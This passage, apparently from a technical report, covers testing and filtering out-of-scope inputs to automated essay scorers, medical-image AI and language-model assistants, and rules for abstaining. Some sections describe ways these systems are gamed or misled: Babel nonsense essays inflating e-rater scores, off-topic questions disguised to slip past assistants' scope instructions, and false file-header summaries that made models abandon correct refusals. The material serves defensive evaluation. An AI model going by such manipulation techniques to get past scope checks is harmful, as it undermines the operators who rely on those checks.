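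How much a pooled refusal rate overstates a system's safety depends on the mix of near and far inputs, which the tester chooses. An essay system might refuse every far input and 70% of near ones. On a test with 180 far inputs and 20 near ones, it would refuse 180 + 14 = 194 of 200, or 97%. On an even split, it would refuse 100 + 70 = 170, or 85%. Honest mistakes are also likely to be near inputs, since a hospital is more likely to send the wrong patient's X-ray than a picture of a donut. Testers should therefore report results separately for each family and each distance.

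Far inputs, such as black images, still belong in the test because some systems fail on them. Before Ahmed and colleagues trained one model to decline out-of-scope images, it treated black images as real evidence 74% of the time, compared with 38% for near images and 24% for images from another field. Training on all of these kinds nearly eliminated the failure on black images, reducing it to 0.4%, but the rate was still 24.4% for near images and 3.5% for images from another field. An AI judge counted the failures and tended to overcount them compared with human readers, but this contrast is far too large for that to explain. Refusals of valid images also rose after training, from 2.6% to 14.8%.

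"Near" and "far" don't have fixed definitions. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, call an input near if it belongs to a class left out of training from the same dataset, and far if it comes from another dataset. The version of their detector that did best on near inputs averaged 83% on them and 94% on far ones, but on COVID-19 scans it did better on near inputs, at 89% against 71%. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) sorts 14 medical datasets into near, far and "shifted but still valid". One of its classifiers looks for Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. CT scans of the same people carry the same diagnoses, so by strict definition they are valid, but the paper counts them as near because CT shows brain shrinkage less clearly and the classifier could hardly be expected to handle them. It counts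 scans from another MRI setting as still valid, whereas MedOOD treats two other settings as out of scope. A score on near inputs therefore means little unless the tester states what was changed.

Gutbrod and colleagues found that detectors that do well on everyday photographs are often not the best choice for medical images. Test inputs should therefore come from the scorer's own field, even if using a ready-made set from another field takes less work.

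### When the label is wrong

A test can also mislead because some of its "out-of-scope" inputs are valid. The best-known case concerns ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used to train and compare image classifiers. To test detectors of out-of-scope images, researchers had long used other photo collections that supposedly contained none of these classes. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random pictures from each of eleven such collections. An object from one of the 1,000 classes appeared in 59.5% of the pictures from Places, 57% of those from Species, and 2.5% of those from the cleanest collection, a set of plants.

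Some of the overlap was in the class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. The rest was accidental, like an aeroplane in a picture labelled "sky", and comparing the class lists would not have found it.

These errors biased the results against better systems. One picture showed a flying fox, a bat that is not among the 1,000 classes, but the background contained oranges, which are among them. A strong model confidently recognised the oranges, and the test counted that as a failure to notice an unfamiliar picture. A weaker model guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for caution. In Species, more than 85% of the pictures that one strong detector apparently got wrong contained an object from the 1,000 classes.

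Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a replacement, NINCO, by checking every picture by hand and removing any that showed, or might show, a valid object. It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They recommend publishing results for each class, because a good average can hide failures. The detector with the best average accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, often as bagels. They also added "unit tests", simple synthetic images that any detector should catch. Some are plain black, white or grey, much like the input from a covered camera lens. One detector that relies on a network's internal features accepted all of these when paired with one network and none when paired with another.

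Later work has moved toward cleaner test sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO alongside ImageNet-OOD, a hand-curated set of 31,807 pictures. *COSTARR* (2025) excludes test sets with more than 20% contamination from its main results. *ICONIC-444* (2026) avoids the old collections and provides 3.1 million industrial images.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding relabelling so far. It started with 2,597 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that an earlier review had failed to assign to any class. Two annotators labelled each picture separately, with help from an AI description and a reverse image search. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they dropped the picture unless all three agreed. They confirmed 655 pictures as out of scope, found an object from an ImageNet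 class in 962 and could not settle 980. Of the 474 pictures that the earlier reviewers had marked as belonging to no class, 197 contained an object from one.

With the same network and the best detector for each set, 65% of the 655 pictures got past the detector, compared with 16.9% of NINCO's. The 65% should not be read as a typical failure rate, because people had already mistaken every picture in the set for a member of a valid class. Dropping the 980 disputed pictures probably lowered the rate, since they were likely among the hardest. Testers who drop inputs should publish how many they dropped.

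A test can mislabel a whole class of inputs as out-of-scope if the model was trained on that class. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) reports that a detector of unfamiliar documents scored 0.326 on memos, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar and the label was wrong. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets found a below-chance score in only one, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes making near inputs by splitting one dataset's classes into "in" and "out". A tester who does this must ensure that the scorer has never trained on the "out" classes.

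If an operator's scope statement excluded memos, however, the label "out" would be correct and 0.326 would be a real failure. The two people who confirm the labels therefore need to work from the scope statement rather than a list of what the scorer was trained on.

Near inputs will take most of their time. When two people judged whether responses in the test by Ahmed and colleagues counted as failures, they disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to near images and 13 of 140 responses to blank ones. For the exam board, if readers disagree about whether the essay on free buses addresses a question about banning cars, the seventh condition is too vague, and rewriting it will help more than outvoting one of them. When testers recheck the labels of inputs that the system got wrong, they should also recheck an equal number that it got right. Otherwise they will correct the labelling errors that lowered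 the system's score but leave those that raised it.

### How many inputs are enough

Suppose the scorer refuses all 30 poems it receives. It may still fail on some poems, and simple arithmetic shows how many. If the true rate of silent failure is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

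(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Trials without a silent failure | True rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

After 30 trials without a failure, the scorer could still be giving a mark to as many as one poem in eleven. With 300 trials, a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

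When failures are common, the number of inputs determines how precisely the test measures the failure rate. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that the standard error of a rate measured on *n* inputs is at most 1/(2√*n*). For their 655 pictures, the standard error is at most just under two percentage points, which gives a margin of about four points either way. With 30 inputs the margin could reach 18 points, so a measured rate of 50% might really be a third or two thirds.

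The limit holds for each family separately. If a scorer has no failures on ten families of 30 inputs, or 300 trials, its average failure rate across the families is probably below 1%. But it might never fail on nine of the families and fail on 5% of poems. It would then pass all 30 poem trials about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The exam board can claim a rate below 1% for poems only after 300 poems without a failure. To be 95% confident that all ten families are below 1%, it needs about 530 trials without a failure in each, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong grows with the number of claims.

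The trials must also be independent. Three hundred poems made by changing one word at a time in the same poem amount to little more than one trial. Deriving all ten families from the same base essays causes the same problem less obviously, because an essay that confuses the scorer in one form may confuse it in others. Ahmed and colleagues treated each question and its four images as one unit when they calculated their margins, so the 4,000 rows in their final test counted as only 1,000 units.

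Finally, the figure applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A test on three hundred poems from a Victorian anthology supports a claim about Victorian poems, but it is weak evidence about song lyrics or the verse that students type into an exam, and no evidence about kinds of input that nobody thought of. If the board has old scripts that examiners rejected because they were poems, a random sample of those is more useful than a larger number of poems from a book.

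The same arithmetic applies to the controls. If a scorer refuses none of 300 unusual but valid essays, we can estimate that it wrongly rejects less than about 1% of similar essays. Running thousands of inputs through a scorer costs little, but two people have to read each one. At two minutes per essay for each reader, 300 inputs in each of ten families would take 200 hours. A board that doesn't have that much reading time could use a program to check word counts, use only 60 inputs in each family where a failure would do little harm, and have the readers concentrate on essays that answer a different question from the one set.

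## The case for checking inputs before they are scored

Checking whether a text is an English essay on the set question is a different task from judging how good the essay is. Many builders of large testing programmes conclude that this check needs a separate mechanism, which they can read, test and change without changing the scorer.

Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006), in *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*, apply this idea to language software in general as well as to exams. When an input is unsuitable, they write, the program can reject it, set it aside for special treatment or ask the user to change it. If the program processes it as usual, users may lose confidence in the program and get ideas about how to game it. All three worked for ETS, the maker of e-rater. They did not consider a low mark sufficient protection and wanted to stop the system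 from scoring unsuitable essays at all.

ETS still describes automated scoring systems as typically checking whether a response is suitable before scoring it, and flagging essays that are off-topic, repetitive, memorised or of unusual length. Texas does something similar in STAAR, its state school tests. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from the regional education service ESC Region 13, lists the conditions that send an answer to a human scorer, including blank answers, too few words, mostly duplicated text, another language, text taken mainly from the exam material, and signs that the answer is off-topic. The Texas Education Agency judged in *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) that this routing was performing adequately.

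A separate check is also easier to maintain. Suppose an exam board lowers its minimum essay length from 150 words to 120. With a separate check, the board edits one number and reruns a few test essays. If the scorer has learned from its training data to treat short essays as unsuitable, the board has to retrain it and then show that the marks for ordinary essays have not shifted.

### Three places for a filter

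An automated scorer typically captures a response, computes features such as the number of grammatical errors, and turns those features into a score. *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018), also from ETS, describes how a filter can follow each of these steps.

After capture, a filter can use the raw text or recording to detect a faulty microphone, a blank answer, a foreign language, a copied question or an answer on another topic. Keyboard banging is easy to recognise because a program that labels each word's part of speech will produce sequences of labels that no normal sentence contains.

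A filter that runs after feature generation can use the outputs of the scorer's internal components, which in a speaking test include the transcript and the speech recogniser's confidence in it. An empty transcript means there is nothing to score, even if the recording seemed fine. Attempts to game the scorer are harder to catch at this point, because they can shift the features enough to inflate the score without making any component fail.

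A filter that runs after scoring can use the score and, in some designs, a measure of the scorer's uncertainty. It can send uncertain cases to a person, but it may not be able to show what was wrong with the input.

Yoon and colleagues preferred separate filters to a single classifier that could sort all responses into "scorable" and "not scorable", because each filter can have its own threshold and follow-up. For example, a candidate whose microphone failed needs another attempt, whereas an examiner should read an off-topic essay. An operator may also want strict filters in a university entrance exam and looser ones in a practice test.

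In one high-stakes English exam, a human reads each essay before e-rater processes it. If the reader finds it unscorable, a second person reviews it and e-rater gives no score. Yoon and colleagues report how often each filter flagged essays in a sample of more than two million, and the average final score of the flagged essays.

| Reason for the flag | Share of essays flagged | Average final score, from 0 to 5 |
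|---|---|---|
| The human reader finds the essay unscorable | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| A program detects gibberish or another language | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| The essay is too unlike the training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| A component, such as the parser, reports unreliable output | 0.06% | 1.09 |

A person had already removed most of the gibberish, so the gibberish filter's low flag rate does not show how well it would work alone. The filter for unfamiliar essays flagged roughly 19,000, and their average score of 2.65 suggests that many were ordinary. Yoon and colleagues say this kind of flag is deliberately cautious and sometimes catches reasonable work.

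Researchers used 6,000 answers from a practice test to build filters for SpeechRater, which scores spoken English automatically. People judged 10.1% of the answers unscorable: 7.0% had recording failures, 3.0% were silent, and 0.1% were in another language. A filter can catch recording failures and silence, which made up most of the unscorable answers, without understanding English.

The basic filter caught 80% of the unscorable answers among the 1,998 set aside for testing. Adding a rule that flagged recordings the speech recogniser had probably transcribed badly raised this to 90%, but the system then also refused 4% of the answers that people could score. SpeechRater's scores for these refused answers were less accurate, differing from human scores by an average of 0.83 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 0.48 for the answers the system let through.

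### Finding an off-topic essay without examples

Higgins and colleagues were working on Criterion, ETS's online writing service for schools. To recognise off-topic essays, Criterion needed 200 to 300 human-scored essays on the same question. But teachers could write their own questions, and no such essays existed for a new question, so they needed a method that worked from the text of the question alone.

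Their program first gives each word in a text a weight:

weight = (1 + log *tf*) × log(*D*/*df*)

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the text, *D* is the number of documents in a large reference collection, and *df* is the number of those documents that contain the word. A word found in few documents therefore counts for more than a common one, and the program ignores words such as "the". It then treats the weights as the coordinates of a vector and calculates the cosine of the angle between the essay's vector and the question's. The cosine is 1 if both texts contain the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

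A fixed cut-off on this number doesn't work, because some good essays share few words with the question. So the program also compares the essay with 34 other exam questions and ranks all 35 by similarity to the essay. The essay passes if the question it was supposed to answer is near the top.

For an essay on school uniforms, for example, a question about banning cars would rank well down the list. An essay on free buses would be harder to catch, because the question about cars may well rank first if no other question in the list concerns transport.

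Higgins and colleagues tested the method on about 8,000 school essays written for 36 questions, using essays on one question as off-topic answers to another. When they accepted any essay whose assigned question ranked in the top ten, the method wrongly flagged 6.8% of valid essays and missed 22.9% of off-topic ones. The generous cut-off explains most of the misses, because even a random ranking would put the wrong question in the top ten of 35 about 29% of the time. They accepted the misses because they thought it worse to tell a student wrongly that an essay was off-topic than to miss one that was. Their best method that used training essays wrongly flagged 4.7% of valid essays and missed 28.2% of off-topic ones.

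A copy of the question would pass the ranking check, because that question would rank first. Students also submitted what the researchers call irrelevant musings, the most common kind of off-topic essay in practice. In one, a student wrote a letter to the computer apologising for her laziness. Similarity to the question cannot identify both kinds, because copied questions are too similar to it and musings are not similar enough.

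Higgins and colleagues therefore trained a second filter on five features: the essay's similarity to the question, its length, the share of its words that do not appear in the question, the variety of its vocabulary, and the frequency of words addressed to a reader, such as "hello" and "thanks". The filter wrongly flagged 3.0% of valid essays and missed 25.7% of those written in bad faith.

### The Babel essays

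The Babel generator, which produced the nonsense essays mentioned earlier, turns a few keywords into random text that is grammatical and full of long, rare words. One of its sentences is "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) tested e-rater on such text in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They had the generator write about a thousand essays for each of 100 real exam questions. They give the total as 106,239, although their counts for the five exam tasks add up to 109,211. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 and did not attach a warning to any of them. A 2016 version gave more 3s, but even a 3 was far higher than the essays deserved. In a high-stakes exam, unlike on a practice website, a human would also read the essay, and ETS would typically discard e-rater's score if the two scores differed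 widely.

E-rater computes about a dozen features and combines them in a linear formula. Babel essays contain no spelling mistakes, link their paragraphs with suitable phrases and use advanced vocabulary, and each of these raises the score.

Cahill and colleagues then compared the features of Babel essays with those of real essays that had received similar e-rater scores. They used a statistic that is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. For sophistication of vocabulary, it was 1.00 in all five tasks, so the Babel essays were completely separate from the real essays on this feature, but the scoring formula still raised their scores for it.

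A classifier can treat the same value as a sign that something is wrong. The researchers trained one on 165,070 essays, using only the features that e-rater already computed. When tested on another 41,260, it correctly identified all 21,851 Babel essays and all 19,409 real ones. This is strong evidence for a separate check, because e-rater's features already contained the information needed to reject the Babel essays, but its scoring formula could only convert that information into marks.

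They also ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real exams to find out how often it would flag genuine candidates. The paper's abstract reports 76 flags, but its table lists 1, 1, 0, 12 and 76 for the five tasks, a total of 90, or about one essay in 4,800. The abstract appears to report only the last task. Human readers had judged 58 of the 90 essays unscorable and given 31 a score of 1. The remaining essay had a score of 2, which the abstract also omits.

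This low count suggests that the classifier would disturb very few honest candidates. It does not measure how much nonsense the classifier would catch, because candidates are unlikely to produce Babel essays in an exam. The perfect result applies only to further essays from one generator on the same 100 questions. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that they addressed only one way of gaming e-rater and expect essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify.

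They also tried a more general check, which measures how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. It separated Babel essays from real ones fairly well on four of the five tasks, with values of 0.90 to 0.98 on the same scale of overlap. On the fifth task, in which candidates compare two sources, the value was only 0.60. A check for incoherence might also detect nonsense from other generators, but this one was less accurate than the check built for Babel.

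### Scope checks for language models

Developers who build a scorer or an assistant from a language model usually state its scope in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any input. They can rely on the model to follow those instructions or add a separate check that screens inputs before they reach the model.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. It used system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt described what the assistant should answer, what it should refuse and how to refuse. A scorer whose instructions define its scope faces the same problem, although these assistants answer questions rather than give grades.

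The out-of-scope inputs were 3,351 exam questions on academic subjects. Lei and colleagues also had another model disguise each one as a normal request for the assistant without changing the underlying question. For an essay scorer, the equivalent might be a recipe introduced as an argument about traffic. The table shows how six of the models performed in English.

| Model | Valid questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
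|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Without a separate check, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused nearly everything they should have, which weakens the case for adding one. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested. But the results varied unpredictably from model to model, and an operator could not have guessed from the others that Claude 3.5 Haiku would answer more than nine in ten plain off-topic questions.

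Better instructions can help, but not reliably. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of valid ones. But Gemma-3 (27B), given the same sentence, accepted 37% of valid questions, down from 74%. An operator who relies on instructions therefore has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

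One failure also made others more likely. In the role of a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3% after it had answered one. A scorer that marks a batch of essays in one conversation might have the same weakness. A separate check that examines each input on its own would avoid this problem.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe such a check, a small classifier that estimates from the system prompt and the user's input the probability that the input is off-topic. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used it internally since September 2024. Because the system prompt states the scope, a developer can apply the classifier to a new system without first collecting examples, much as Higgins and colleagues needed only the text of a new exam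 question. The operator chooses the probability at which to refuse an input, and can retrain the classifier without changing the main model. The check takes about 0.03 seconds per input.

Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate their training and test data. On 17,201 pairs of system prompts and inputs, their best classifier caught 99% of off-topic inputs, and 99% of its flags were correct. A fixed similarity cut-off, which Higgins and colleagues had found ineffective, caught 42%. Instructing GPT-4o to refuse off-topic requests caught 97%.

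Real inputs appear to be much harder. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a similar check at JPMorgan Chase and tested it on real queries to a chatbot for a cash management product. People had labelled 154 of the queries as acceptable and 46 as off-topic. The check was right 76% of the time, slightly less than the 77% it would have achieved by letting every query through. Its macro F1 score, which gives both classes equal weight, was 0.66. These two figures imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 acceptable ones.

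GPT-5.2, working from instructions alone, scored 72% and 0.45, which implies it caught only about two of the 46. Another language model wrote those instructions, so a careful developer might get better results. The test was also small and involved a single chatbot. Still, the gap between 99% and about half is a good reason to test a check on real inputs before relying on it.

### Checking that a scan is fit to read

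Some hospitals already check images before an algorithm reads them. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* describes commercial software that first identifies the body part and the type of scan, so that each scan goes to the right algorithm. The software then looks for problems such as patient movement, metal, or too little contrast in the arteries. Only scans that pass go to the aneurysm detector. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* presents an eye-screening tool with three neural networks. One identifies which part of the retina a photograph shows, another decides whether the photograph is good enough to grade, and the third looks for disease.

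Other checks don't need to analyse the image. Medical scans usually come as DICOM files, which have a header with details such as the body part and the scanner settings. *State of the AI* describes algorithms that a radiology department built for itself. Written rules based on the header details determine which scans go to which algorithm, and staff check these rules during a limited rollout before the algorithm goes into full use.

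It would be convenient if one general model that reads both images and text could do all of this. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such models on problems that a clinician would notice before attempting a diagnosis. Each of the 1,880 tasks shows a grid of four or nine medical images. In 1,175 tasks, one image does not belong, for example because it is upside down or shows a different part of the body. The other 705 are controls in which every image belongs.

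The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 63.2%, compared with 88.4% for human experts. False alarms were the worst problem. Qwen3-VL-8B got 68.9% of the tasks with an odd image right but only 2.9% of the controls, because it nearly always reported a fault. If it had screened inputs for a diagnostic algorithm, it would have rejected almost every valid set. GPT-4o got 22.7% of the controls right, compared with 95.7% for the experts.

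The form of the question also affected the results. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, scored 86.1% at locating the odd image when the answer was free text, but 23.6% when it was multiple choice. An operator who tested one form and deployed the other could badly misjudge the model's accuracy.

Most of the 17 models were small or already old when Khan and colleagues tested them, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026. Hospitals also don't normally present unrelated images in a grid. The results are better evidence about the models a hospital might run cheaply on its own computers than about the limits of the technology.

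### Filters that miss and filters that fail

Critics of separate checks point out that each one catches only the kind of input it was built for. The ranking of exam questions does not catch a copied question, and the Babel classifier was trained on the output of one generator. Chatbot essays may pass every traditional check because they are fluent, on topic and the right length. ETS acknowledges that generative AI has changed some of the assumptions behind existing scorers, and that e-rater scored AI-generated essays higher than human readers did. Developers can add a check for a new kind of input only once they know about it.

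The check itself can also fail. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some of e-rater's flags worked more consistently than others. *SkinAgent AI* (2026) describes a skincare assistant that rejects photographs with no face or several faces and adds a caveat when the quality is doubtful, but reports no figures for how often this check wrongly accepts or rejects a photograph.

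*Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, 2026) documents a less obvious failure. Doctors track the growth of a lung nodule by comparing CT scans, which have to cover the same part of the chest. Avelar took 60 matching pairs, created defects by removing slices in three ways, and asked several models whether each pair was fit to compare. Claude Haiku 5.5 spotted nearly all the defects from the images, but it also rejected many valid pairs.

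Avelar then gave the model a summary of the file header that falsely described the defective pairs as complete. Haiku abandoned 2% of its correct refusals when the summary arrived together with an image that showed missing slices as black, and 91% when the summary arrived after it had answered. Across the models tested, a neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so being asked again does not by itself explain the reversals. Adding a sentence that told the model to trust the image if it disagreed with the summary reduced Haiku's reversals to 1%. A hospital that used the check without that sentence and tested it on images alone would not have found the problem.

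The same study provides the best reply to the critics. Avelar wrote a simple rule that compares the extent and brightness of the two images row by row and rejects the pair if they differ by more than 3%. The rule uses no machine learning and ignores the header. Across two ways of displaying each pair, it missed one of 360 artificial defects and none of 48 real mismatches. Avelar recommends validating inputs outside the model wherever possible.

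Many scope conditions can be checked this way. A program can test four of the exam board's seven conditions (readable text, language, length and original wording) without judging what the essay means. These checks cost almost nothing to run. A tester can confirm that the length check refuses an essay of 149 words and accepts one of 150. If a candidate appeals, the board can point to the exact rule. A language check on the recordings could have stopped Schellmann's German answers before the tools scored them.

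A separate check for the board's other conditions, such as whether the essay addresses the question, is easier to test and replace than the scorer, but the judgement itself is no easier to make. The check by Higgins and colleagues missed almost a quarter of off-topic essays, and the one at JPMorgan Chase missed about half of off-topic queries. Operators should expect errors on that scale until a test on their own inputs shows otherwise.

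Even a simple rule can rely on the wrong evidence. If a file loses slices in transfer but its header still describes the complete scan, a rule that reads only the header will accept the incomplete file. Headers are useful for sending scans to the right algorithm, but a check that the scan is complete has to examine the image.

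## The case for a scorer that measures its own uncertainty

Supporters of a second view argue that no list of forbidden inputs can be complete, so the protection should not depend on one. The exam board's ten families of test input, for example, include poems and recipes but not chess moves or the source code of a game, and next year's candidates will send something else. These supporters want the scorer to measure how unsure it is, or how much an input differs from its training data, and to abstain when either measure is too high. The retina reader that flagged 96% of everyday photographs works this way, so its developers did not have to write a rule for them.

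To put this into practice, an operator needs a rule for when to abstain and an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty to apply it to. The rule is more than fifty years old and easy to derive, but a trustworthy estimate is much harder to get.

### When refusing costs less than answering

The rule, which Chow published in 1970, compares two costs. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs *c*. If the scorer's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Refusing costs *c* whatever the truth is. The scorer should therefore answer when 1 − *p* is no more than *c*:

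answer if *p* ≥ 1 − *c*

If the penalty is 0.2 for a refusal and 1 for a wrong answer, the scorer should answer only when the top probability is at least 0.8. At 0.7, answering would bring an average penalty of 0.3, which is more than the penalty for refusing. At 0.9, the average penalty would be only 0.1. At exactly 0.8, the penalties are equal, so the scorer could either answer or refuse.

The 0.2 is the operator's judgement that one error is as bad as five refusals. A board with examiners available might set it at 0.05 and require 95% confidence before the scorer answers. With two classes, a value above 0.5 means the scorer never refuses, because the higher of the two probabilities is always at least 50%.

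Some errors are often worse than others. Suppose that missing a cancer carries a penalty of 1, a false alarm 0.1 and a refusal 0.05. If the chance of cancer is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for answering "clear" and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for answering "cancer". Refusing has a lower penalty than either, even though the top probability is 90%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule in a form that covers such cases, which is to abstain when every answer has a higher expected penalty than refusing.

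Franc and colleagues also prove that the same kind of rule is best for an operator who can't assign a numerical loss to a refusal. An exam board might allow at most 2% of the marks it issues to be wrong, and answer as many cases as that limit permits. A hospital might have time to read 500 scans by hand, and want as few errors as possible on the rest. In both cases the best strategy is to rank the inputs by the expected loss from answering and refuse those above a cut-off.

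*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) derives an equivalent rule for scorers that return a number. If the penalty for an error is its square, the best score is the average of the plausible marks, and the scorer should refuse when their variance exceeds the penalty for refusing. For an essay that deserves a 3 or a 4 with equal probability, the best score is 3.5 and the variance is 0.25. For one that deserves a 1 or a 5 with equal probability, the best score is 3 and the variance is 4. With a refusal penalty of 1, the scorer would mark the first essay and refuse the second, which would otherwise have received an ordinary-looking 3.

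All this assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that a scorer is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%. Cheng and colleagues note that such probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. If a network reports 95% for cases that it gets right only 75% of the time, Chow's rule will accept them at an average penalty of 0.25 each, when the penalty for refusing them would have been 0.2.

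The simple form of the rule also assumes that one of the available answers is correct, which is never true of an out-of-scope input. Suppose an input has a 15% chance of being out of scope, and scoring an out-of-scope input is as bad as any other error. If the scorer gets 90% of similar in-scope inputs right, its answer will be right only 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the time, so with a threshold of 0.8 it should refuse. At best, the softmax output gives the 90% but no estimate of the 15%.

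*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) separates foreign inputs from ambiguous ones by adding a class for "none of these". The system rejects an input as foreign if that class is the most probable, answers if a known class passes the threshold, and otherwise rejects the input as ambiguous. Whoever receives the case can then get a second opinion on an ambiguous scan or return a foreign one to the sender. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best strategy must trade off catching likely errors against catching foreign inputs, whereas most detectors produce a single number for both.

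### Four signals of uncertainty

The most common signal is the highest class probability, max p(class *k*). A classifier already computes it, so the operator only has to choose a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls it a general-purpose baseline that is still hard to beat. Its weakness, as described earlier, is that raw outputs of 4 and 1 give the same top probability, 95%, as raw outputs of −10 and −13.

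The energy score uses the overall level of the raw outputs as well as the gap between them:

energy score = log(Σ_j e^(z_j))

For raw outputs of 4 and 1, the energy score is log(e⁴ + e¹), or about 4.05. For −10 and −13, it is about −9.95. (Some papers reverse the sign.) Both inputs have the same top probability, but the second input's much lower score suggests weaker evidence for every class. However, standard training rewards a network only for its probabilities, which stay the same if every raw output rises by ten, so it doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar input will produce low outputs.

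A third approach ignores the answer and measures distance from the training data. The developer runs the training examples through the network and records the features that its last layer uses to choose a class. For each class *c*, the developer calculates the average feature vector, μ_c, and for the features as a whole a matrix Σ that describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The usual measure for a new input with features *f* is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

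distance² = min over *c* of (*f* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ_c)

The matrix puts differences on a common scale. Suppose there is one class and two unrelated features, the first with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An input with values of 13 and 60 is three standard deviations from the mean on the first feature and one on the second, so its squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10. Without the scaling, the difference of 10 on the second feature would outweigh the difference of 3 on the first, even though the latter is more suspicious.

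Finally, a developer can train several networks separately and check whether their answers to the same input disagree. A method that takes less computation, called dropout, is to run one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. If the answers vary widely, the scorer has probably not learned much about inputs of this kind.

Disagreement is different from doubt. Suppose two models each give a scan a 50% chance of showing a tumour. Now suppose that one model gives 100% and the other 0%. The average is 50% in both cases, but in the first the models agree that the scan is ambiguous, while in the second they contradict each other. Entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even split, separates the two:

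entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

The entropy of the average is 1 bit for both scans. For the ambiguous scan, each model's entropy is also 1, so the disagreement is 0. For the disputed scan, each model's entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1. In theory, more training data should reduce disagreement but not ambiguity, so many researchers have considered disagreement the better sign of an unfamiliar input.

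### Error against coverage on ten cases

A stricter threshold leaves more cases unscored, whichever signal the system uses. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system scores. Selective risk is the share of those scored inputs that it gets wrong, which is the error rate that matters to someone who relies on the scores. In the invented example below, a classifier assigns a top probability to each of ten cases. Case 2 is out of scope, so any answer to it is wrong.

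| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Right? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If an error costs 1 and a refusal 0.2, the thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors among scored cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
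| None | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 90% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2.2 |
| 0.80 | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2.0 |
| 0.97 | 20% | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2.6 |

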